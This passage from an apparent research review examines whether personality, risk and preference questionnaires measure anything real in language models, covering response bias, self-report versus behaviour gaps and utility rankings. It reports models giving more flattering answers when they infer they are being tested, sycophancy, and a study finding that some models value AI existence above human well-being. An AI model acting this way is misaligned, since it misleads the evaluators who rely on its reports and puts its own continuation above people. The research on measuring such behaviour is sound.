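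To find out which measure better reflects a person's disposition, researchers need evidence that is independent of both questionnaires and the laboratory. Bagaïni and colleagues propose hospital visits, share portfolios and arrest records. Each would have its own distortions, since a portfolio depends on wealth and an arrest record depends on the police. The evidence would also have to cover enough areas of life. *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* lists 100 risky choices that people consider relevant today, including whether to accept a new job, have children or tell the truth. Few researchers have tested whether their laboratory tools generalise to such choices.

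## What questionnaires measure when a language model answers them

Researchers have begun to give language models the same questionnaires they give people, including much of the risk battery that Frey and colleagues used in Basel and Berlin. Models usually answer, and their scores often resemble those of a particular kind of person. Whether the scores mean what they would in people depends on how models produce them and on what researchers compare.

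### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word (or part of a word) is in a piece of text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it by people describing themselves. The result, called a base model, can answer a questionnaire in the voice of almost anyone. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. This later training also shapes what the model writes about itself. If developers reward replies in which the assistant denies having feelings, the model will probably disagree with "I often feel lonely", whether or not it has anything like loneliness.

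In a typical study, researchers send the model one statement, such as "I worry about things", with a scale from 1 to 5 and an instruction to reply with a single number. They often start a new conversation for each item, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the five numbers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 20% |

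If the researchers sample from these probabilities, they get a 4 in about 45% of runs. If they always take the most probable answer, they get a 4 every time. They can also average the numbers, weighted by probability, which gives 3.65. Some researchers add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described character.

Starting a new conversation returns an unchanged model completely to the state it was in before it answered, which researchers can't do with a person. Repeated answers from the model therefore meet Borsboom's condition for true replications. Researchers can average a thousand independent answers, but the average still includes any constant bias, such as a preference for high numbers.

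### What counts as a respondent

Correlations can only be calculated across respondents who differ, and it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent when a language model answers. Runs of one model differ only through random sampling, so a thousand runs are not equivalent to a thousand people. Personas differ more, but only because researchers have written different descriptions. Different models are the closest equivalent to different people, but most studies include at most a few dozen, and many of those are closely related models from the same developer.

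The choice can completely change a result. Suppose three models each fill in two questionnaires, one on risk-taking and one on sociability, as three different characters. Each cell in this invented table shows the risk score, then the sociability score.

| | Cautious clerk | Ordinary person | Stunt performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Model B | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Model C | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 6, 4 |

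Within each model, the two scores correlate at 1 across the characters, because every model portrays the stunt performer as more daring and more sociable than the clerk. The models' average scores are 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 5 and 3, so the correlation across models is −1. Across all nine pairs of scores, the correlation is 0. All three figures are correct, but the first describes how models portray people and the second how models differ from one another.

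Researchers can also correlate answers across items, but this easily produces high correlations. Nearly any chatbot will agree that it likes to help people and disagree that it enjoys hurting them. If two models both answer 5, 5, 1 and 1 to four such items, their answers correlate at 1, even though nothing in those answers distinguishes one model from the other. The woman's values at 30 and 50 correlated at .80 largely for the same reason.

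### Evidence that the scores are meaningful

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the most detailed case for taking the scores seriously. A peer-reviewed version later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and read the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible responses. Each model answered under 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 5 ways of introducing an item, 5 ways of presenting the scale and 50 short self-descriptions, such as one of a character who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter.

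For two of the most capable models, GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. The average correlation was .87 for a smaller Flan-PaLM model further trained to follow instructions, but only .05 for a base model of the same size. Scores for different traits were also related, with an average absolute correlation of about .42 in GPT-4o. In a multitrait-multimethod analysis, the large gap between .90 and .42 suggests that the questionnaires distinguish between traits.

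All the variation in this study comes from the personas and the wording, so the results show that GPT-4o portrays a given character consistently, even when the description includes little about personality. They don't show that GPT-4o has a personality of its own, just as an actor who answers two questionnaires as a shy man hasn't shown that he is shy. The same applies to *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a long clinical inventory under 100 personas, with and without added psychological traits, and found alphas mostly around .8, similar to those in people.

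In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used another method to get varied answers from the same model. They asked four older OpenAI and Meta models 13 questions about Amazon's product recommendations, such as whether they were useful and easy to understand. They picked the first question at random and filled in a random answer themselves. The model then answered the other questions one at a time, seeing all the earlier answers each time. The results generally met the usual criteria for validity, although LLaMA-2 fell short on convergent validity.

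These correlations are weak evidence of a disposition, because the researchers supplied the first answer themselves. If the first answer is that recommendations make shopping more "enjoyable", a model that understands English will probably also answer that they make it more "interesting". The method tests whether a model can give answers that fit the earlier ones, which is close to what Arnulf and colleagues predicted from the meaning of the words alone.

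In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead compared models with each other, without giving them human characters to play. Nine models answered seven questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into categories, and tested whether these could identify the model behind a run they had not seen. Using the answers alone, the classifiers were right 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

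This is good evidence that models differ in lasting ways, at least over the week or so when the researchers collected the answers. But being able to tell the models apart doesn't show how they differ. If one model usually answered 4 and another usually answered 3 whatever the question, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly.

### Agreement with contradictory statements

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested whether differences of that kind explain models' scores. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, treating each model as one respondent and presenting each item in a new conversation. About half the items are reverse-worded. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

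Suppose a model answers 4 to both. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the answers cancel out, and the model is neither anxious nor calm but has a bias of one point towards high numbers. In general, if θ is a respondent's level of the trait, b its bias and m the middle of the scale, its average answers are

forward-worded items: θ + b  
reverse-worded items: 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The averages should therefore correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait, and positively across those who differ mainly in bias.

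The correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from .61 to .81 among the models. With enough items, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2, which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The models' correlations remained positive without the five models that had answered every item with the same number.

Such a bias can make a questionnaire look very reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, answers were most consistent when all the items were worded in the same direction, with an alpha of .85 to .96. Consistency fell to around zero when about half the items were reversed. A researcher could therefore change a model's personality score by choosing different items. The model that answers 4 to everything would score 4 for neuroticism on the forward-worded items and, after reverse scoring, 2 on the others.

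Some models leaned towards low numbers, so the bias isn't simply acquiescence. It also affects lottery questions, where it can be a preference for one label or position. A model that favours option B will look bold when B is the gamble and cautious when B is the safe choice, so researchers need to vary which option comes first.

More capable models had less of this bias. Ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. The other 46 models were open, and many were small, so the 81–90% figure is weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

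That figure is also a ratio, and like reliability it depends on how much respondents differ. If training gave every model a similar level of agreeableness, even a small bias would account for most of the differences between their scores. The result is strong evidence against ranking models by their questionnaire scores, but it doesn't show that any particular model lacks a tendency. Meyer and colleagues also caution against concluding that models have no dispositions.

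Serapio-García and colleagues used a Big Five questionnaire with the same 300 items and found alphas in the mid to high .90s for some models. The items are balanced, so a preference for high numbers can't explain these alphas. The two studies tested mostly different models and compared different things. The characters a model plays can differ clearly in neuroticism while the models themselves, answering without a character, differ mainly in how they use the scale.

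### Wording, language and missing answers

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score. Shao and colleagues repeated their test with reworded instructions that had a similar meaning. Scores changed little for the two GPT-5.4 models but more for others, especially on a questionnaire about moral principles. The two rounds were more than two months apart, so updates to the models may explain some of the changes.

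The models' answers also varied with language. Models generally gave more weight to authority, loyalty and purity in Chinese, and to fairness in English. They also scored higher on agreeableness in English. Classifiers trained to tell the models apart in English identified them in Chinese with up to 78% accuracy, and those trained in Chinese reached up to 73% in English. Much of what distinguishes the models therefore carries over between languages, but a score from one language can't be treated as a score for the model in general.

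Models also leave many questions unanswered. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reported surprisingly high refusal rates when eight earlier models took human personality tests. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 13% of items had no usable answer even after five attempts, rising to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models left 36% of the items on one extraversion scale unanswered, but fewer than 4% of those on dominance or the enjoyment of cruelty.

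Missing answers aren't random. Classifiers could identify models from them alone 67–78% of the time. If a researcher leaves them out, a model's extraversion score will depend on which items it answered. If the researcher presses the model to pick a number, the score may reflect that pressure. A model doesn't go to parties, so a refusal to say whether it enjoys them may be the most informative answer it can give.

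### Whether the answers have a human structure

Factor analysis of people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire should recover about five factors. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that language models' answers did not separate clearly into five factors when the models were prompted to imitate different personality types. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes further evidence that factor models developed from people's answers fit language models' answers poorly.

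The structure of models' answers can also look more human than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used 37 models to simulate people answering workplace surveys. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the models' factors matched the human ones with an average similarity of .86, where 1 is a perfect match, but the similarity expected by chance was .76. Across the surveys, about two-thirds of the pairs of subscales meant to measure different things were too closely related to count as distinct.

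Other researchers have found the expected structure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that simulate particular people. In four models' answers, Big Five items fell into the five expected groups, and this grouping hardly changed when the researchers resampled the data. The results may conflict partly because the prompts contained different amounts of information about the people being imitated and because models have improved.

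Neither result settles whether models have dispositions. The five factors summarise how people differ, and models could differ in lasting ways that follow another pattern. A model that reproduces the human pattern when imitating people may only have learned which traits go together, as Hommel and Arslan's model did.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) supports the explanation that models may give similar ratings to related questionnaire items because the wording makes the relation obvious. When models rated the items, the value or trait that each item was meant to measure accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. But when the study measured how likely the models were to generate various responses, the likelihoods varied almost as much among responses expressing the same value or trait as among responses grouped at random.

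### Flattering answers

In people, social desirability bias depends partly on who is asking and why. Salecha and colleagues reported something similar for models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). Models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more flattering answers about their personality when several questions appeared together, which made it easier for the models to infer that they were taking a personality test. Telling a model that it was taking a test had about the same effect as asking five questions at a time. The bias was stronger in larger and newer models.

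Asking one question per conversation should therefore help, but probably not completely, because "I see myself as someone who is talkative" sounds like a test item even on its own. Reverse-worded items don't remove the bias toward admirable answers, in models or in people. In Meyer and colleagues' analysis, a model that always picked the more admirable answer would appear low in neuroticism rather than biased.

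Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a questionnaire that paired equally flattering statements about different traits, so that no choice would make the respondent look much better. Nine models answered as characters whose intended personalities the researchers knew. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted strongly towards the flattering options. The paired statements greatly reduced this shift and still largely recovered the intended personalities. This test requires a known personality to compare the answers with, which nobody has for a model that isn't playing a character.

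Methods that reduce social desirability bias in people may not work in models. In a factorial survey experiment, respondents judge hypothetical cases in which several details, such as a person's age, sex and nationality, vary at once. This makes it harder for people to see which detail the researcher is studying. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) ran four such experiments on eleven models and found that social desirability still had strong effects, particularly in models trained to follow instructions and on questions involving gender or race.

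### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Most of these studies start with the traits that a questionnaire is supposed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, instead asked what distinguishes models from each other. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, anxiety and well-being, sending one item per request and assigning no persona. They summarised each model's answers to each questionnaire in a single score, using weights estimated from the models' answers rather than the official scoring rules.

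They then computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and the next component for 12.0%. If every pair of questionnaires correlated equally strongly, 47.1% would correspond to correlations of about .46, ignoring the sign. With 45 unrelated scores from 50 models, we would expect the largest component to account for only about 8%.

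Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily models claim human experience. Models with high scores were more likely to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset, or that they are confused about how they feel. Models from the same developer sometimes had very different scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro −7.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.3, the lowest of all.

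The researchers tested this interpretation by asking the same models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about whether to claim experiences for themselves, they should disagree less when describing someone else. Variation between models fell by about 61%, and the items with large falls included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to items with larger falls correlated at .86 with the component. However, both scores use the same original answers, so we would expect some agreement. Asking for a typical answer could also make models more alike on any subject, although the fall differed between items in a fairly repeatable way.

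Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items on six properties. Among the 289 items that could be analysed, those rated as more about inner life tended to relate more positively to the component (r = .23), and those rated as making a respondent look better tended to relate more negatively (r = −.39). Both associations remained after allowing for the other properties. Models with higher scores on the component therefore tend to claim more inner experience and give less flattering answers about themselves than models with lower scores.

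Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component, not 22.1% of the differences between models. None of the six captures a preference for high or low numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found to be very important. Seven of the ten items with the most negative relations come from a single questionnaire, on which 1 normally means "very true for me" and 4 "very false for me". If the models saw that version, their low numbers meant agreement, and the direction of the scale may explain some of the pattern.

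The 47.1% describes one summary score per questionnaire, not the models' raw answers, and reducing each questionnaire to its first dimension may favour whatever tendency the questionnaires share. Individual answers were much noisier. When three items appeared twice with identical prompts, models gave the same number in only 70.5% of cases. But when 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same scale, models' averages correlated at .92, so the noise largely cancelled out.

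A high score is not evidence that a model has experiences, and neither a high nor a low score is evidence of lying, despite the dimension's name, Pinocchio. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that developers' training produces the dimension by rewarding agreeable answers and discouraging models from presenting themselves as human, but they didn't compare models before and after that training. Scores differ widely between models from the same developer, which makes it less likely that developers are aiming for a particular score.

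The component doesn't rule out dispositions either, since a lasting readiness to claim feelings would be one. But that readiness is not what an anxiety questionnaire is meant to measure, and it may depend on how researchers ask. In another version of the test, the models had to answer according to whatever in their own processing most resembled the human experience in question. A single component still dominated, accounting for 41.3% of the variation. Yet when the researchers scored the models with the weights based on the fall in disagreement, the resulting ranking correlated at only .48 with the ranking from the original prompt.

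## Whether a model's questionnaire scores match its behaviour

A model that describes itself as cautious may take risks when given a task. Developers would like questionnaire scores to predict such behaviour, because a questionnaire takes minutes, while observing a model at work takes thousands of conversations. Several research groups have tested whether the scores predict behaviour by giving the same models both questionnaires and tasks.

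### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses. They compared the scores with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game in which turning over more cards is riskier. Others measured stereotyping, honesty about the model's own confidence, and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to someone else's opinion.

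The training that turns a base model into an assistant reduced the variability of self-reports by at least 40% and made the correlations between traits more like those in people. From the questionnaires alone, we might think that this training had given the models something like a personality.

But the scores were a poor guide to behaviour. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should make about 5% significant, so some scores probably were related to behaviour. Of the significant associations, however, only 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, which is little better than chance. Qwen 235B matched the expected direction in 82% of cases, while most other models were close to 50%.

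Han and colleagues also prompted models to be agreeable, using three styles of persona prompt, and tested how well a model's scores predicted whether the prompt was in use. A rise of one standard deviation in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was in use by about 37 to 81, depending on the style. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. A prompt describing a self-controlled character raised reported self-regulation but didn't reliably change how models played the card game.

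The change in reported agreeableness is unsurprising, since a model that has just been told it is kind and cooperative only has to repeat this. The sycophancy result is more informative, but interpreting it requires assuming that an agreeable character would give in, when a kind person can also stick to an answer she knows is right.

When *The Personality Illusion* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, its abstract reported the same conclusions.

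### Asking about a particular act

One objection is that even in people, broad traits predict single acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. If so, Han and colleagues may have held models to a standard that people don't meet.

This explains why few associations were significant, but not why nearly half of the significant ones were in the opposite direction to the one expected. If every trait's true correlation with behaviour were .20 and each association were tested on 18 models, only about 12% of the tests would reach significance, but about 97% of those would be in the expected direction.

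Some of the same researchers then tried narrower questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In people, such questions predict actions better than broad trait questions do, because they are about a specific action. For example, the researchers asked whether a model intended "to flip cards carefully" in a card game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether it sees itself as cautious.

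The study ran each model under 54 conditions, which varied the randomness of its output, its standing instructions, and which of two opposite policies the questions described, such as avoiding losses or pursuing gains. It correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour across these runs. The questions came before the task, and neither referred to the other.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour averaged .40 across sycophancy, honesty and risk-taking. That is close to the .47 that Kocielnik and colleagues cite for intentions and behaviour in people. On the same three tasks, the best-correlated Big Five trait reached only .06 or .07. Across all four tasks, 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

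The comparison probably favours the narrower questions because they came in two opposing versions, so the reports could vary. Self-reported extraversion, by contrast, may hardly vary between runs of a single model.

The .40 average also excludes the fourth task, on stereotypes, where the correlation was −.59. Including it lowers the average to .25. In runs where a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its responses followed stereotypes more closely. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this inverse relation, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The stated intention can still help predict behaviour, but a developer who took it at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

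### Why a shared conversation can create agreement

A language model calculates each word from all the text in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Suppose a model has no tendency to resist a group or to follow it, and answers at random when asked which it would do. When the group then disagrees with it, its earlier answer is still part of the text it is continuing. People who announce a plan usually follow it, so the model will probably do what it said. Its reports and behaviour could correlate perfectly within conversations, even though both would vary at random from one conversation to the next.

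The questions can also influence the behaviour directly. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. Dohmen and colleagues could only put other questions between the risk item and the lottery, but researchers testing a model can remove the earlier answer altogether by starting a new conversation.

Kocielnik and colleagues also did this, using the same settings and instructions in both conversations. The last two columns of this table show how strongly each measure correlates with itself across the two set-ups.

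| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly repeatable, but their sycophantic behaviour was not. Without the questionnaire in the conversation, they behaved differently and the link between reported and actual sycophancy disappeared, while most of the link for honesty remained. If we treat the last two columns as rough reliabilities, noise would limit the correlation for honesty to √(.81 × .45), or .60, and the observed .53 is close to that limit.

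The honesty result may still not reflect a disposition of the model itself. The separate conversations had the same standing instructions, and an instruction that encourages caution could affect both how confident a model says it is and how it acts on that confidence. In that case, the tendency would belong to the model together with its instructions. That is good enough for many purposes, since a company that deploys a model usually writes the instructions and keeps them fixed.

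The −.02 correlation for sycophancy concerns differences between runs of the same model, so models could still have a steady level of sycophancy. A model that gave in 80% of the time under every condition would have a very stable tendency, but its runs would not differ in a way that a correlation could measure. To find out whether models that report more independence are more independent, researchers need to compare models with each other.

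Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 detailed character descriptions, which generally made their self-reports more stable between conversations but did not restore the agreement between those reports and behaviour. When the two were measured in separate conversations, the characters raised their correlation only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and lowered it from .53 to .38 for honesty. A company that gives its chatbot a character may therefore change how the chatbot describes itself more than how it behaves.

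### Questions written for models

Another objection is that the Big Five describe how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. A questionnaire about enjoying parties or worrying often could miss a model's tendencies even if the model could describe them accurately.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the answers gave five factors, including guardedness (caution and refusals), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement) and responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request). Each factor had an alpha of at least .93, and the same factors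 appeared in both halves of the data.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent every model 20 everyday requests, five times each. Three AI models rated all 2,500 responses for the same five tendencies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The correlations below are calculated across the 25 models.

| Tendency | Self-report and human raters | 95% interval | Self-report and AI raters | Human and AI raters |
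|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | −.21 to .46 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.54 to .23 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.49 to .16 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.33 to .47 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | −.18 to .70 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | −.07 to .18 | .13 | .51 |

Human and AI raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences between the models, but self-reports mostly didn't predict them. Guardedness is the clearest case because human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

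The intervals for individual tendencies are wide. For both boldness and responsiveness, the data are compatible with a correlation of .40 and with a negative one. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The 25 models tested also provide less evidence than 25 independent models would, because several come from the same developer and probably had similar training.

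The mean is more precise, with an upper limit of .18. Correcting for noise in the human ratings and the questionnaire would raise that limit only to about .28. Human raters also judged each model on many responses, which should have made a general tendency easier to detect than in a single act. These results are good evidence that borrowed human traits weren't the main reason for the earlier failures, but they don't rule out a weak relation like the one between broad traits and single acts in people.

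The rating scale itself may be part of the problem. Contreras also wrote self-report items that described a situation and offered four possible actions. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on agree-or-disagree items about the same tendencies.

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated much more strongly with AI raters' scores (.53) than with human raters' scores (.18). A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI raters might have concluded that it worked. Models may have learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like, and apply them both when describing themselves and when judging others. But the difference between the correlations was only just significant (p = .042). With five such comparisons, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong even if no real differences existed.

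### Advice and answers to real requests

A questionnaire item and a task can also fail to match because they concern different situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by building their tests from the questionnaire items. They reworded 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became a recommendation to do so. They then used a language model to turn each statement into realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

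After three people checked every scenario, 2,262 remained. Ten other people said which action they preferred in each. Twenty-five models, instructed to commit to one course of action, gave advice in their own words, and another model classified it.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports, using only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do. When nearly everyone favours one action, a model may recommend it because it is obviously sensible, regardless of the model's general tendency. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios used. Self-reports also often failed to show which models would express a trait more than others.

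The self-reports may have had little to predict, though. Even in scenarios that divided people evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. If models mostly give the same advice, their rankings depend on small differences. The high agreement within each model is also evidence of steady tendencies in particular situations, even though the models' questionnaire answers described their advice badly.

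*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares models' questionnaire answers with their answers to real requests that people had made to chatbots, advice columns or forums. The study covers eight open models and 104 requests, each with five possible responses. A group of 681 people had rated how well each response matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. The researchers could therefore link a response to benevolence, for example, if people who valued benevolence tended to say the response matched their thinking.

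They then calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, and ranked the ten Schwartz values and the Big Five traits by the average likelihood of the responses linked to each. Two values questionnaires produced similar rankings, with a mean rank correlation of .74, but these correlated with the ranking from the responses at only about .30. For traits, the rankings from two questionnaires correlated at .77 with each other and at .26 and .11 with the ranking from the responses.

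These rankings contain only ten values or five traits, so the results for individual models are very noisy, ranging from −.80 to .90 for the traits. The likelihoods may also depend on things other than values. Power ranked higher in the responses than in the longer values questionnaire for all eight models, perhaps because the responses linked to power used more ordinary phrasing. The researchers checked that differences in length didn't explain the gap between the two methods, but phrasing is harder to rule out.

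The same requests and responses did have some use as a test of values and traits in people. When the researchers tested the links on participants they had not used to find them, participants tended to identify with responses that matched their questionnaire scores, though the pattern was faint even in people.

The study also suggests why models look more coherent on questionnaires. Models could usually tell which value or trait an item measured, but they recognised it in responses to real requests only about as often as chance. To test whether this mattered, the researchers disguised the items. For instance, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The intended trait then explained 24% of the variation in ratings, down from 49%. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Disguising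 the items also brought the questionnaire rankings somewhat closer to those from the responses. Part of the mismatch therefore seems to come from models recognising what an item measures and answering accordingly.

Persona prompts produced a similar mismatch. When the researchers told models to answer as an older or right-wing person, for example, scores on the longer values questionnaire generally shifted in the same direction as real group differences in European survey data. The likelihoods of the responses also shifted, but in directions unrelated to those differences.

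### Which reports have predicted behaviour

Models' reports of a specific intention match their behaviour best, mainly when the report is still in the conversation as the model acts. Even then, the match varies by model. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the average correlation between report and behaviour within one conversation was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had reported.

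In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (.65) and LLaMA 3.3 70B (.66), kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had come closest to the human pattern in Han and colleagues' work, fell from .72 to −.14. Separate conversations are the more useful test for most purposes, because people rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire about a topic before asking about it.

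When models are compared with each other, self-reports of verbosity are the most promising. In the study by Contreras, they correlated at .40 with human ratings, which is about 71% of the noise ceiling. But models that called themselves verbose didn't clearly write more words (r = .12). They were somewhat more likely to offer further help without being asked (r = .35, interval .01 to .64). The reports may therefore reflect a habit of adding extras more than the length of the responses.

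More capable models may not behave more like their self-descriptions. In *ActTraitBench*, a comparison of 14 models, the behaviour of the larger and more capable ones often matched their self-descriptions less closely, although those descriptions were highly consistent.

The match varies so much between models and tasks that a developer would have to measure a model's behaviour before deciding whether to trust its self-reports. Questionnaires were attractive because they save work, and this requirement removes much of that saving. They would still save work if a match on a few tasks predicted a match on others. The four tasks that Kocielnik and colleagues used give little reason to expect this, since in separate conversations the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was positive for honesty, about zero for sycophancy and negative for stereotypes.

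## Whether a model's choices show stable preferences

Researchers can have a model choose between options instead of asking it to describe itself. A single choice reveals little, but with thousands, researchers can test whether one ranking explains nearly all of them. Some of these rankings look alarming, so it matters whether they reflect dispositions that affect what a model does in other situations.

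### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, gives each option a number u, its utility, and predicts choices from the difference between utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over sorting a list in 80% of trials, and sorting a list over converting temperatures in 70%. The difference in utility is ln(.80/.20) = 1.39 for the first pair and ln(.70/.30) = 0.85 for the second. The utility of writing a poem should then be 2.23 higher than that of converting temperatures, and the model should choose the poem about 90% of the time. If it does so in only 60% of trials, no set of utilities fits all three results.

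Researchers check how well utilities fit a model's choices by estimating the utilities from most of the pairs and predicting the choices in the rest. The share predicted correctly is called the held-out accuracy. Researchers also count cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles.

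Position bias can distort these utilities, just as it distorts models' answers to lottery questions. If a model has no preference but picks the first option 75% of the time, an option that always comes first will seem to have a utility 1.10 higher than the other option's. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this false lead, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one that chooses at random.

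### Rankings that become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two states it would prefer, told it to answer only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders.

They fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the utility of each outcome varies from occasion to occasion around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ:

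P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

More capable models made more decisive choices, and a single utility scale described their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of the values are objectionable, such as valuing an AI's own existence above human well-being.

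The absence of cycles in a model's choices is weaker evidence of values than it sounds, because any consistent rule would avoid them. For example, a model that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle. Similarly, the prices people say they would pay can be orderly even when they start from an arbitrary number. A model might also avoid cycles because it has learned roughly how good most people think each outcome is, and a more capable model would have learned this better. That explanation works less well for rankings that few people would endorse.

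These choices are also stated preferences, since the model doesn't receive what it picks. People's hypothetical choices often differ from what they choose when the results are real, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found discrepancies in models too. It used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

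### When "it depends" is an option

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. If it chooses based on some minor difference between the options, the researchers will record a ranking that exists only because they required a choice.

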